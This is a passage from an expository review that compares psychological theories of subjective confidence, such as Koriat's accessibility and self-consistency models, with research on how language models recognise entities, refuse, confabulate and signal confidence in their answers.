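The misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film "20 Angry Men" also activate the unknown-name feature, although both presumably call up plenty of material about Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*. These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that the feature depends on recognising the exact name rather than on how much related material is available. However, the known names were chosen because the model could recall facts about them, so they were both familiar and had plenty of accessible information, and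 this selection method cannot separate the two explanations.

The researchers tested whether the features affect behaviour by steering the model, which means adding a feature's direction to its internal activity. With the unknown-name feature added, the chat version of the smaller Gemma model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It would also refuse to answer about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly and could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.

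Steering also changed how the model retrieved facts. Some parts of the network, called attention heads, carry information about a person or film from the name to the point where the model writes its answer. They attend more to known names, and adding the unknown-name feature made them attend less to the name. Familiarity has a similar role in Koriat and Levy-Sadot's account of people, where it determines whether a memory search goes ahead.

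The most direct evidence on confidence comes from asking Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given name. Adding the unknown-name feature to known names shifted its reply away from "yes", and adding the known-name feature to unknown names shifted it slightly towards "yes". Even without steering, the model leaned towards "yes" for unknown names.

### How recognition can switch off a refusal

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how such features interact in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The name Michael Batkin was unfamiliar to the model, and when the researchers asked which sport he plays, it apologised and answered that it could find no record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered basketball.

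"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, which incline the model to refuse by default. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen that inclination. If the model recognises the name, features specific to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features. The model then gives the answer that the rest of the network produces, such as basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. It refuses the same question about Michael Batkin because it doesn't recognise the name, so the "can't answer" features stay active.

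This arrangement fails when the model recognises the name but lacks the fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-entity features were active, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the refusal, and the model then produced a plausible title because it associated him with deep learning. Asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model responded that it could not confidently name a paper.

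Interventions mostly supported this explanation. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the known-entity features for Karpathy strongly enough, it refused to answer. But activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make it refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

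If errors happen because nothing triggers a refusal, a made-up answer need not have a distinct internal signature. Consistent with this, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a search of a small model's features found several connected with the wording of refusals but none that marked an invented answer.

### Do models rely on these features?

Strong steering can change a model's behaviour by means the model does not normally use. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) therefore repeated the Gemma experiment with more realistic changes. The original kind of steering still raised the share of unknown names on which the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. But setting the unknown-name feature near the top of its natural range, at the name itself, raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from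 no change.

They also copied the feature's value from questions about unknown names into matching questions about known ones. This reproduced about 12% of the normal difference in how often Gemma declined, which again was not reliably different from zero. So this single feature is at best a small part of what makes Gemma decline.

Familiarity may still matter, since a model could spread the information over many features. Che and Li tested this with a broader direction, the average difference in activity between known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value from unknown to known names reproduced 89% of the difference, but removing it from unknown names eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, copying reproduced 27% and removal eliminated 61%. Other parts of the network may compensate for the removal, which could explain the low figure for Llama. These results support a role for recognition,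 but not a simple switch that works the same way in every model.

One of their tests asked models about the same thing under a common name and a rare one, such as the game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". The common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. Familiar wording therefore helps models retrieve facts, unlike Reder's priming, which made people more confident without improving their recall. This means high confidence is often justified when a name is familiar. The errors come from cases like Karpathy's, where the name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the particular fact.

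Even when a model's activity distinguishes familiar names from invented ones, the model may not decline to answer. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, used models' activity before they answered to separate real Polish names from invented ones in all four model families tested. But only one of the twelve models, Gemma-4-12B, refused questions. It refused questions about seven of 42 well-known athletes, mostly those with the lowest familiarity scores. This supports the familiarity account without steering, although it rests on very few refusals. Steering along a familiarity direction could raise Gemma-4-12B's refusal rate on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and lower it on unknown names from 73% to zero.

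*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar divide when it tested models on people's names. Some often replied that they did not know the person, while others always produced a confident-looking biography. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the internal direction that best identified invented places, such as "Norlandia", made refusal less likely. Refusals are therefore a poor guide to a name's familiarity, because they also depend on how developers trained the model to respond. A stated rating or an answerability judgment may have the same problem, as Gemma's habitual "yes" suggests.

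### Familiar fiction and invented words

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) studies familiarity without relying on refusals. It compares real statements, both true and false, with two kinds that are neither true nor false. Fictional statements are about things a model has probably read about, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Synthetic statements use invented words, such as a city of Norminsk in a country called Jamoates. Some of the invented words had the same mix of letter pairs as the fictional ones, so that spelling alone would not explain a difference.

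The researchers put 100 fictional or synthetic statements in a prompt, followed by a true statement, and asked 21 open models whether the last statement was true, false or neither. They counted the true statements that each model accepted without the 100 added statements but not with them. For statements about where cities are, the median share was 51% or 53% after synthetic statements, depending on the type, and 27% after fictional ones. For word definitions, it was 49% or 67% after synthetic statements and 34% after fictional ones. The difference was less clear for medical statements.

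Each prompt contained the same number of added statements, so the amount of supplied text does not explain the gap. Familiarity seems to have a separate effect, although fictional names may also lead a model to retrieve more information from its weights. The statements that models stopped accepting often involved obscure concepts, such as ptomaine and nard, which is also consistent with an effect of familiarity.

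This is weaker evidence about confidence than it may appear. The study measured whether models changed their verdicts, not how sure they were, and it varied how familiar the surrounding text was, not the question. Answering "neither" counted as giving up a true statement, and a hundred meaningless sentences might make that answer more likely. When the researchers instead retrained a classifier on the models' internal activity, treating the added statements as true, fewer than 8% of the true statements changed category.

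### Where the two accounts disagree

A famous person usually has a familiar name and many accessible facts, so both accounts predict high confidence. Telling the accounts apart requires questions that have either a familiar name or easily accessible answers, but not both. If the question is who taught a film star piano as a child, the star's name is familiar but few candidate answers come to mind. The opposite happens with the nationality of an unknown footballer whose surname looks Icelandic, where an answer is easy to produce even though the name is unfamiliar.

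| Question | Familiarity alone | Accessible answers alone | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous person, obscure attribute | High confidence | Low confidence | Fairly high confidence |
| Obscure person, easy answer | Low confidence | High confidence | Low confidence |

The predictions for the famous person depend on what counts as accessible. Koriat's original model includes everything that comes to mind, so recalling many facts about the star's films could raise confidence even if none of them were about piano lessons. The table uses Koriat and Levy-Sadot's narrower measure, the number of possible answers. The error about Karpathy fits both accounts, because the name was familiar and titles of deep-learning papers were easy to produce.

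The question of which sport Michael Batkin plays is a better test, because his name is unfamiliar but a sport is one of the easiest answers to produce. When the researchers removed the chat format and let Claude 3.5 Haiku complete the sentence, it answered "pickleball." In the chat format it refused to answer, as the familiarity account predicts.

But unfamiliar names do not always have this effect. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested models with invented subjects and 15 kinds of fact, and the models often answered when they should have refused. For some kinds of fact, a fairly simple formula converts a model's representation of a subject into its representation of the answer, and this formula gives a plausible result even for a subject that does not exist. The paper found that models tended to invent more answers for these kinds of fact, which suggests that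 an easily produced answer can outweigh an unfamiliar name.

Both cases concern whether a model answers, so they don't show how confident it is. A direct test could use Koriat and Levy-Sadot's sets of four questions, replacing the students' replies with a model's yes/no judgment of answerability. If the combined model holds for language models, making answers easier to produce should raise J, the probability of "yes", mainly when the name is familiar. If J rises just as much for invented names, familiarity does not control whether accessible material counts toward the judgment.

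## The view that confidence reflects how consistent the answers are

Accessibility and familiarity don't account for whether the clues that come to mind agree. Someone whose five clues all point to one answer has more reason to be confident than someone whose clues conflict. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) proposed that people's confidence in a chosen answer depends mainly on this agreement. Accessibility is still a separate influence in the theory.

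### Choosing between two answers

Koriat's model applies to questions with two possible answers, such as whether Toronto or Venice is further north. A person might think of Canadian winters, Italian sunshine and where each country is on a map. Koriat calls these representations, a term that covers facts, associations, images and anything else that influences the choice. Each representation favours one of the cities, and the model gives them all equal weight. The person picks the city that most of them favour. They then judge their confidence from a general sense of how much the representations conflicted, without going back over each one.

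Suppose that 70% of the representations this question can bring to mind favour Toronto, and that a person samples seven of them. Seven is Koriat's rough estimate. People could list only about three reasons per question, but many clues are hard to put into words. Koriat measures consistency with an index:

consistency = 1 − √(p × q)

Here p and q are the shares of the sample that favour each city. The index runs from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for complete agreement.

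| Split among seven representations | Chance that Toronto wins this way | Chance that Venice wins this way | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 0 | 8.2% | 0.02% | 1.00 |
| 6 to 1 | 24.7% | 0.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 to 2 | 31.8% | 2.5% | 0.55 |
| 4 to 3 | 22.7% | 9.7% | 0.51 |
| Total | 87.4% | 12.6% | |

A person would choose Toronto 87% of the time, and on average 74% of their sample would support the choice. When they chose Venice, only 61% would support it. They would therefore tend to be more confident when choosing Toronto, although Venice is further north.

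A person who answers again later will draw a different sample and may change their mind. Koriat therefore regards confidence as, in effect, a prediction that they would make the same choice again. In a test of this idea, three students matched foreign words with English ones, repeating the same 84 items 20 times, on successive days where possible. All three were more confident, by 2 to 6 percentage points, when they gave their usual answer to an item than when they gave the other one. In a larger study with general-knowledge questions, students repeated 95% of the answers they had been more confident about and 74% of the rest.

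If confidence reflects consistency, that could explain some overconfidence, since people can be consistently wrong. On 36 general-knowledge questions, students' average confidence was 12.4 points higher than their accuracy, but 12.8 points lower than the rate at which they repeated their answers. The second gap may be so large because students remembered what they had said the first time.

### Sample variance and sample size

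Koriat compares confidence to a statistical test. A pollster who asks seven voters about two candidates will trust the result more if six favour the leader than if only four do. If voters were evenly divided, a given candidate would get at least four of the seven votes half the time, but at least six only about 6% of the time. The size of the poll also matters. Twelve out of 14 is the same proportion as six out of seven, but a given candidate would get at least 12 of 14 votes by chance only 0.6% of the time.

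In this analogy, self-consistency corresponds to sample variance, or how much the voters disagree. Accessibility corresponds to sample size, because a question that brings more to mind gives the person a larger sample. Koriat means the comparison informally and does not suggest that people calculate probabilities like these.

Koriat added accessibility because the prediction from consistency alone was wrong. If most representations strongly favour one answer, people who choose it should be very confident, and the few who choose the other should not be. So across questions, confidence in the common answer should rise as confidence in the rare answer falls. Koriat calculated that the correlation should be about −0.85, but across 104 general-knowledge questions it was 0.69, so some questions made people confident whichever answer they chose.

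Koriat attributes this to the number of clues a question brings to mind. Koriat predicted average confidence in the common answer from the share of people who chose it (for consistency) and average confidence in the other answer (for accessibility), with a multiple correlation of 0.82. But confidence in the other answer measures accessibility only indirectly. People were also more confident about questions they rated as more familiar, so the cue-familiarity account could explain part of this result.

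The self-consistency model concerns choices already made. Consistency may matter less before a person chooses an answer, since disagreement among answers did not seem to lower students' quick judgments in Koriat's five-second test.

### Confidence in the answer most people give

In this model, Koriat assumes that people with similar experience draw on much the same pool of representations, so the answer most people choose should also be the one each person finds most consistently supported. Koriat calls this the consensuality principle, meaning that confidence tracks how many people give an answer, not whether it is correct.

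The idea came from a puzzling result in 1975. People guessed the meanings of words from languages they had never heard, such as Yoruba, and were right 58% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 54% on complete guesses to 66% on the guesses they felt surest about, as if they could tell when they were right. Koriat therefore included many words that most people get wrong in the 1976 translation study. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.63 across the words that most people got right and −0.43 across those that most got wrong.

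In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) repeated the test with general knowledge. Forty-one students answered 105 two-choice questions and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Koriat counted an answer as the consensus if at least 28 students chose it. The consensus was right on 35 questions and wrong on 13, and the other 57 had no consensus. On the 13 with a wrong consensus, students' confidence averaged 69%, but only 23% of their answers were correct.

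Thirteen questions is a small number, and ordinary tests contain few questions that most people get wrong, because people usually get more questions right than wrong. Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, therefore gave 120 students a balanced test, with 62 items that most people got right and 62 that most got wrong. The items covered general knowledge, geography, the lengths of lines, the areas of shapes and other people's preferences.

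| Relationship between confidence and accuracy | Common answer right | Common answer wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 study, gamma | 0.47 | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2018 study, gamma | 0.29 | −0.21 | 0.05 |
| 2018 study, AUROC | 0.600 | 0.432 | 0.516 |

On the balanced test, students' confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When Koriat scored confidence against the common answer instead of the correct one, AUROC rose to 0.591. In another study with a representative selection of questions, people were right 79% of the time, and AUROC scored against the correct answer was 0.674. How well confidence appears to track correctness therefore depends heavily on the questions. The 2018 paper brings together 16 experiments that included items people often got wrong, and the relationship between confidence and correctness reversed on those items in every experiment.

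Consensus may not fully explain confidence. In the 2008 study, Koriat matched the 13 questions where the consensus was wrong with 13 where it was equally strong but correct. Students were 15.8 points more confident in the common answer than in the other when the common answer was right, but only 4.8 points more confident when it was wrong. If confidence depended only on how common an answer was, the two gaps should have been about equal. Perhaps some students who rejected a popular mistake had a good reason to. The AUROC of 0.516 on the balanced test was also slightly but reliably above chance. Any information these students had about correctness itself seems to have had a small effect.

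The reversal does not prove that people sample representations either. William Brewer and Cristina Sampaio suggest that people trust memories that feel familiar, vivid or complete, and that misleading questions can produce such memories too. Henry Roediger and Andrew DeSoto, who studied false memories of words, argue that a false item can closely resemble what people have stored. Koriat acknowledges that both theories predict higher confidence in the more likely choice. The evidence that confidence follows the common answer is therefore stronger than the evidence for Koriat's explanation of it.

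### Sampling answers from a language model

Researchers can't list the considerations behind a language model's answer, but they can ask it the same question many times and compare the results. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, did this to make models more accurate. They had a model write out its reasoning on a problem up to 40 times, ignored the differences in reasoning, and took the most common final answer:

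chosen answer = the answer a with the largest count of samples that end in a

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" argues that a problem often has several valid routes to its one correct answer, while mistakes are less likely to lead to the same wrong answer. It compares this to how people grow more confident when different ways of thinking lead to the same conclusion. Other researchers later used the size of the majority among a model's sampled answers as a confidence score.

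Voting needs short answers that a program can match. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) extended the idea to longer text by checking each sentence of a response against 20 other responses to the same prompt. They reasoned that if a model has learned about a person, its accounts of that person should agree, while invented details should vary. In one of their five versions, a language model judges whether each of the other responses supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and an unclear reply as 0.5, and the average is the score. If 5 of the 20 responses support a date of birth and 15 do not, the score is 0.75, which suggests that the model invented the date. The other versions compare wording, look for contradictions or generate quiz questions about the text. Newer methods such as *SelfCheck-Eval* (2026) still compare a response with other samples.

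Differences in wording cause a problem for any such comparison. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of tokens but the same answer to a question about the capital of France. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping the samples by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges. The method then calculates how widely the samples spread across the groups:

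semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability of meaning group c, and the sum covers all the groups. The full version estimates P(c) from the token probabilities of the answers in group c. A simpler version, for models whose token probabilities aren't available, uses the share of sampled answers that fall in the group. It performed about as well as the full version.

One of the paper's examples asks for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The correct answer is a mutated protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes named G12D, a different mutation. Suppose that seven of ten samples name G12C in various wordings, two name G12D and one names another protein. Then:

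semantic entropy = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

If seven samples had named G12D and two G12C, the entropy would still be 0.80, because the formula uses only the group sizes and not which group is correct.

| Samples in each meaning group | Semantic entropy | Share giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 90% |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 50% |
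| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 70% |
| 4, 3, 3 | 1.09 | 40% |

Entropy and simple agreement can rank questions differently. Ten answers split 7, 2 and 1 look less certain by entropy than ten split 5 and 5, because they form three groups instead of two, but more certain by agreement, because most of them are the same.

### How well the sampling methods worked

The best argument for these methods is that they find many errors without needing correct answers or extra training. Voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to solutions to which PaLM assigned higher probabilities, accuracy reached only 74.1%. Those probabilities were similar for right and wrong solutions, so agreement gave information about correctness that was missing from the probabilities.

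Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 passages that GPT-3 wrote about people with Wikipedia articles. Human annotators judged only 27% of the 1,908 sentences fully accurate. SelfCheckGPT identified false sentences better than GPT-3's token probabilities did. The researchers avoided very obscure subjects by choosing people with long articles, so the test does not show how well the method works on subjects a model has the least information about.

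The main evidence for semantic entropy is a 2024 *Nature* paper by Farquhar and colleagues. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, including trivia, biomedicine and arithmetic. They sampled ten answers per question and measured how well each score predicted whether a separate answer, generated with little randomness, was right.

| Score | Average AUROC |
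|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy did about equally well for all three model families. The trained classifier got worse on types of question it had not seen in training, a problem semantic entropy avoids because it needs no training. Farquhar and colleagues argued from these results that models have more information about their own ignorance than earlier work suggested. They designed the method to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample. It is not meant to detect errors that a model has learned and repeats.

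All those models are now old, and in later results on harder questions, agreement is a weaker sign of correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) describes a study in which 53 students on a graduate course collected 265,000 answers from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 models to questions from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and AIME, a mathematics competition. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was right was positive in every comparison, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. It was lowest for the largest model on the science questions. That model's answers agreed with each other more than the smaller model's but were no more accurate, and many of its errors came with high agreement.

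Ding also compared agreement with other scores on 50 of the science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. The correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated ratings and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. Combining the scores improved calibration, reducing the ECE to 0.13 from 0.30 for agreement alone. These results suggest that the clear lead Farquhar and colleagues found for a sampling method may not hold for other models and tasks, though they don't directly retest that method, semantic entropy, which was developed for free-text answers.

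Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In Ding's simulation, stopping once the answers reached a consensus cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without adding errors. Similarly, in one version of Koriat's model, a person stops thinking when three representations in a row favour the same answer. This would explain why people choose the common answer faster, even when it is wrong.

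### How far the parallel goes

The arithmetic is the same for people and models. If a model gives the right answer in 70% of samples and the same wrong answer in the rest, a vote among seven samples will be right 87% of the time, as Toronto is in the earlier example. If the model gives the right answer in only 30% of samples, voting reduces its accuracy to 13%. Consistency is therefore a sign of correctness only on questions where the right answer is more likely than the wrong one.

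However, Koriat's samples are considerations within a single decision, while the machine methods sample finished answers. The closest human equivalent to the machine methods is a student answering the same question on 20 different days. Finished answers can agree with each other more than the evidence behind them does. In the Toronto example, 70% of the representations favour the city, but a person would choose it 87% of the time.

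Another difference is that people's answers vary because different things come to mind, while a model's answers vary because a program picks its tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If a model gives two one-word answers probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to about 84% and 16%, so its answers agree more often even though the model itself has not changed. Wang and colleagues used temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, while the other three studies used 1, so a given level of agreement does not mean the same thing in all four.

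Repeating a question in the same form can also hide uncertainty. Ding reordered the options of 48 science questions and sampled the answers again. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer stayed the same across the orders on only 35% of the questions, and the larger model's on 56%. Some of the agreement in the original order must therefore have come from the options' positions rather than their content.

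Koriat's other factor, sample size, has no real equivalent in these methods. How much comes to a person's mind depends on the question, whereas the researcher decides how many samples to draw from a model, perhaps 10 or 50, and uses the same number for every question. An agreement score therefore does not directly measure retrieved volume. A model that knows almost nothing about a subject but always makes the same default guess would get a perfect score.

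A model's samples also come from a different pool than the one Koriat describes. Koriat assumes that separate people, each with their own memory, share most of their representations. The 2008 data support this. When Koriat divided the students into two groups, the groups' rates of choosing the common answer correlated 0.69 across questions, and their confidence in it correlated 0.89. Samples from one model all come from the same weights, so ten matching answers are more like one person repeating an answer than ten people agreeing, and every sample can repeat a mistake in the weights.

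Agreement between different models is closer to consensus among people. Ding found some evidence that models share mistakes as people do. There were 15 science questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Given how often each model chose each option, they would have matched by chance about 31% of the time. The result was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not statistically reliable for Claude Opus 4.7. The numbers are small, and a few of the official answers may be wrong.

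Models that give the same answer may base it on different considerations. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared six models on clinical questions. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average, but the medical concepts they cited in support overlapped by only 9%. This is evidence against a shared pool of considerations like the one Koriat describes, although the reasons a model cites are not necessarily the ones that led to its answer.

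The biggest difference is that Koriat's theory explains where a person's own feeling of confidence comes from, whereas a researcher calculates an agreement score from a language model's answers. The score follows consistency by definition, so it can't show whether the model's stated rating has the same basis. Bartsch (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, gave OpenAI models number sequences that had more than one valid continuation. The models' average consistency ranged from 67% to 82%, but they judged their own consistency poorly, sometimes overestimating and sometimes underestimating it. Even when their answers were consistent, they usually assigned substantial probability to other answers. These models are also old, but the result shows that a model can answer consistently without being able to report how consistent it is.

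Koriat's experiment with the three students suggests a more direct test, which is to ask a model the same question many times and have it state its confidence in each answer. If confidence reflects consistency, the ratings should be higher for the model's usual answer than for a rare one, even when the usual answer is wrong. If the ratings vary from question to question but not between answers to the same question, accessibility or familiarity would be the better explanation.

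## The view that models hold information about their own correctness

The amount that comes to mind, the familiarity of the question and the agreement among answers are indirect signs that an answer is right. According to the oldest theory of the feeling of knowing, people can check directly whether an item is in memory, using an internal monitor. A language model might similarly hold information about whether its answers are correct, separate from any information about volume, familiarity or consistency.

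### A monitor that checks memory directly

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, reported two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, that seemed to support this theory. As Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) describe the method, people first tried to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest. When they couldn't answer one, they predicted whether they would recognise the answer, then chose from a list such as Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. Their predictions were fairly accurate, and Hart took the feeling of knowing as a sign of what is in memory.

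Koriat compares Hart's monitor to a computer's file directory. When someone requests a file, the computer first looks for its name in the directory. It fetches the file if the name is listed and otherwise returns "File not found" without searching the files themselves. A person with such a directory could quickly say "I don't know" instead of searching for an answer they had never learned.

Because the directory is separate from the search, it should stay accurate when the search goes wrong. In Koriat's own theory, the feeling of knowing comes from the search, so errors in the search make the feeling inaccurate too.

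Many psychologists saw the accuracy of people's predictions as evidence for direct access, since it was hard to see how else people could know that they know a name they can't recall. Koriat replies that this accuracy is a by-product of the accuracy of memory itself, because most of what comes to mind is correct.

This reply also matters for language models, because an AUROC above 0.5 shows that a score carries information about correctness, but not that the model has anything like a directory. Hart's monitor would detect only that an answer is stored. For a model that nearly always answers, it is more useful to know whether the answer it gave is right.

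### Why training might produce such information

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also introduced the P(True) measure and trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would be right. These predictions partly generalized to new kinds of questions but were less well calibrated there.

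Two of their results could support either side. P(True) worked better when the model first saw several of its own sampled answers, and the model's confidence before answering rose when the prompt contained relevant documents or hints. Documents and hints make a correct answer more likely, so a model with information about its own correctness should become more confident. But the accessibility model also predicts this rise, because the language model has more material available.

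Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explained how calibration could arise without anyone training for it. They studied base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as chatbots. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the share of answers in the largest group as the confidence score. The base models were well calibrated by this measure.

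Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on how training penalises a model for giving too little probability to the text that comes next. Suppose a model puts 80% on its favoured answer across a set of questions, but that answer matches the text only 60% of the time. Lowering the 80% would reduce the penalty, so training should already have made this correction if it is easy to learn. They argue that it is easy when the model can predict, before it starts writing, which meanings its answers are likely to have. Calibration should therefore be worse when a model reasons at length before answering, because its final answer is then harder to predict. It should also be worse after reinforcement learning, which no longer rewards matching the text. Their experiments matched both predictions.

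A model calibrated in this way matches its training text, which is not always correct. If 80% of the texts about a battle give the wrong date, a perfectly trained model should give that date with 80% confidence. Over many questions, its confidence will still look informative, because texts are right more often than wrong. Koriat makes a similar argument about memory.

### Correct answers that a model does not give

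Psychologists distinguish information that is available in memory from information a person can access at a given moment. A name on the tip of the tongue is available but not accessible. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) used 500 factual questions to look for something similar in eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

As a model processes a question, each layer updates an internal state, and a final step converts the last state into a score for every token. Researchers can apply that final step to earlier states to see which tokens score highest there, a method called the logit lens. Ruscio and Thompson used it on questions where the model did not rank the first token of the correct answer highest. They called the correct answer readable if its best score in the middle layers was higher than the best scores of up to eight other answers to the same kind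 of question. For a question about someone's birthplace, for example, the correct city had to outscore up to eight other cities.

With eight competitors, the answer would be readable by chance one time in nine, or 11%. The logit lens found it readable in 23% to 42% of the failures, depending on the model. A corrected version of the lens found it readable in 33% to 43%, and a classifier trained for the purpose in 27% to 31%. The same kind of classifier trained on random labels managed only 10% to 15%. But the three methods often picked out different questions, and all three found the answer readable in only 10% to 16% of the failures.

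A prompt's wording could also determine whether a model produced a fact. For 18 to 45 questions per model, one format led to the correct answer and another to a wrong first token. When the researchers copied the internal state from the successful prompt into the failing one, late in the network, the correct first token ranked first in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying the state from a different question did so in at most 12%. In these cases the fact was available in the weights, but the failing prompt did not retrieve it.

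None of this measures confidence. It shows that the model sometimes holds the correct answer when it gives another one, but not that anything in the model marks the given answer as wrong. The researchers also had to know the correct answer to look for it in the middle layers. If several candidate answers are partly active at once and the model outputs a wrong one, the correct answer would be readable simply because the model had retrieved it too.

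A readable answer also doesn't seem to be one that the model almost gave. Ruscio and Thompson raised the internal support for the correct first token to the level typical of the model's successes, which made that token the top choice in 83% to 92% of all failures. Readable answers were somewhat harder to recover this way than unreadable ones that had started about equally far behind. When they made the change while the model was writing, the full answer was correct in only 31% to 38% of the failures. An earlier version of the paper divided the models into two types, but it had applied one processing step twice by mistake, and Ruscio and Thompson have withdrawn that conclusion.

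### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

A model's stated confidence rating might reflect something other than correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether ratings predict what a model will do with its answer better than they predict whether the answer is right. The design comes from experiments in which a rat makes a choice and then either waits for a reward or gives up and starts again.

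In the first stage, the model answered a question and rated its confidence, either on a scale of ten labels or from 0 to 100, with no information about the second stage. In the second stage, the model saw its answer again and either committed to it, supposedly showing it to a fictitious user, or abstained, which changed the reply to "I don't know." Kumaran also recorded the probability the model assigned to the letter of its chosen option and calibrated that probability on separate questions.

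The main experiment used four models that answered without reasoning first: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B. Each took two multiple-choice tests, one on obscure facts with four options per question and one on science and mathematics with ten. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities, 0.53 to 0.65 for ratings on the labelled scale and 0.51 to 0.68 for numerical ratings.

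Kumaran then compared how well each score predicted the two outcomes:

decision–truth gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness

Labelled ratings predicted the models' decisions to abstain better than they predicted correctness in all eight combinations of model and test, with a median gap of 0.13. For token probabilities, the median gap was 0.02. The decisions were still related to correctness, since the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

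A gap can arise even if a rating is purely an estimate of correctness. If a model commits whenever its rating is 80 or more, the rating predicts every decision, even if it is a poor estimate. Kumaran therefore removed from each rating the part that the token probability could predict, leaving how much higher or lower the rating was than expected. Kumaran then removed from each token probability the part that the rating could predict.

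| What remains of the score | Median AUROC for correctness | Median AUROC for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled rating, without what it shares with token probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, without what it shares with the labelled rating | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The remainder of the rating carried almost no information about correctness, yet it still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer. Kumaran concludes that the rating partly reflects readiness to commit, because if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should predict neither outcome.

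That argument works only if the noise affects the rating alone. If a model overestimates its chance of being right, that overestimate could both raise its rating and lead it to commit, so the remainder would still predict the decision. The results are good evidence that ratings and decisions share something unrelated to correctness. It is less clear whether to call it readiness to commit or a mistaken belief about correctness.

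Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's internal activity just after it answered, before it received the question about committing. A simple classifier predicted the later decision from this activity with an AUROC of 0.94, while one trained to predict correctness reached only 0.66. Combining the token probability with both ratings predicted correctness about as well, so the classifier found little information about correctness beyond what the model's outputs provided. A more complex classifier might find more. Shifting the activity along a direction linked to stated confidence, but not to token probability, changed how often the model abstained.

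Token probabilities lost their advantage in models that reason before answering. Kumaran tested four such models on up to four sets of questions, and the gap for stated ratings was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. Token probabilities were available for seven of these combinations, and stated ratings separated right from wrong answers better in four of the seven. A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer before writing it, so the probability of that last token reveals little about uncertainty earlier in the reasoning.

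### How much a token probability reveals

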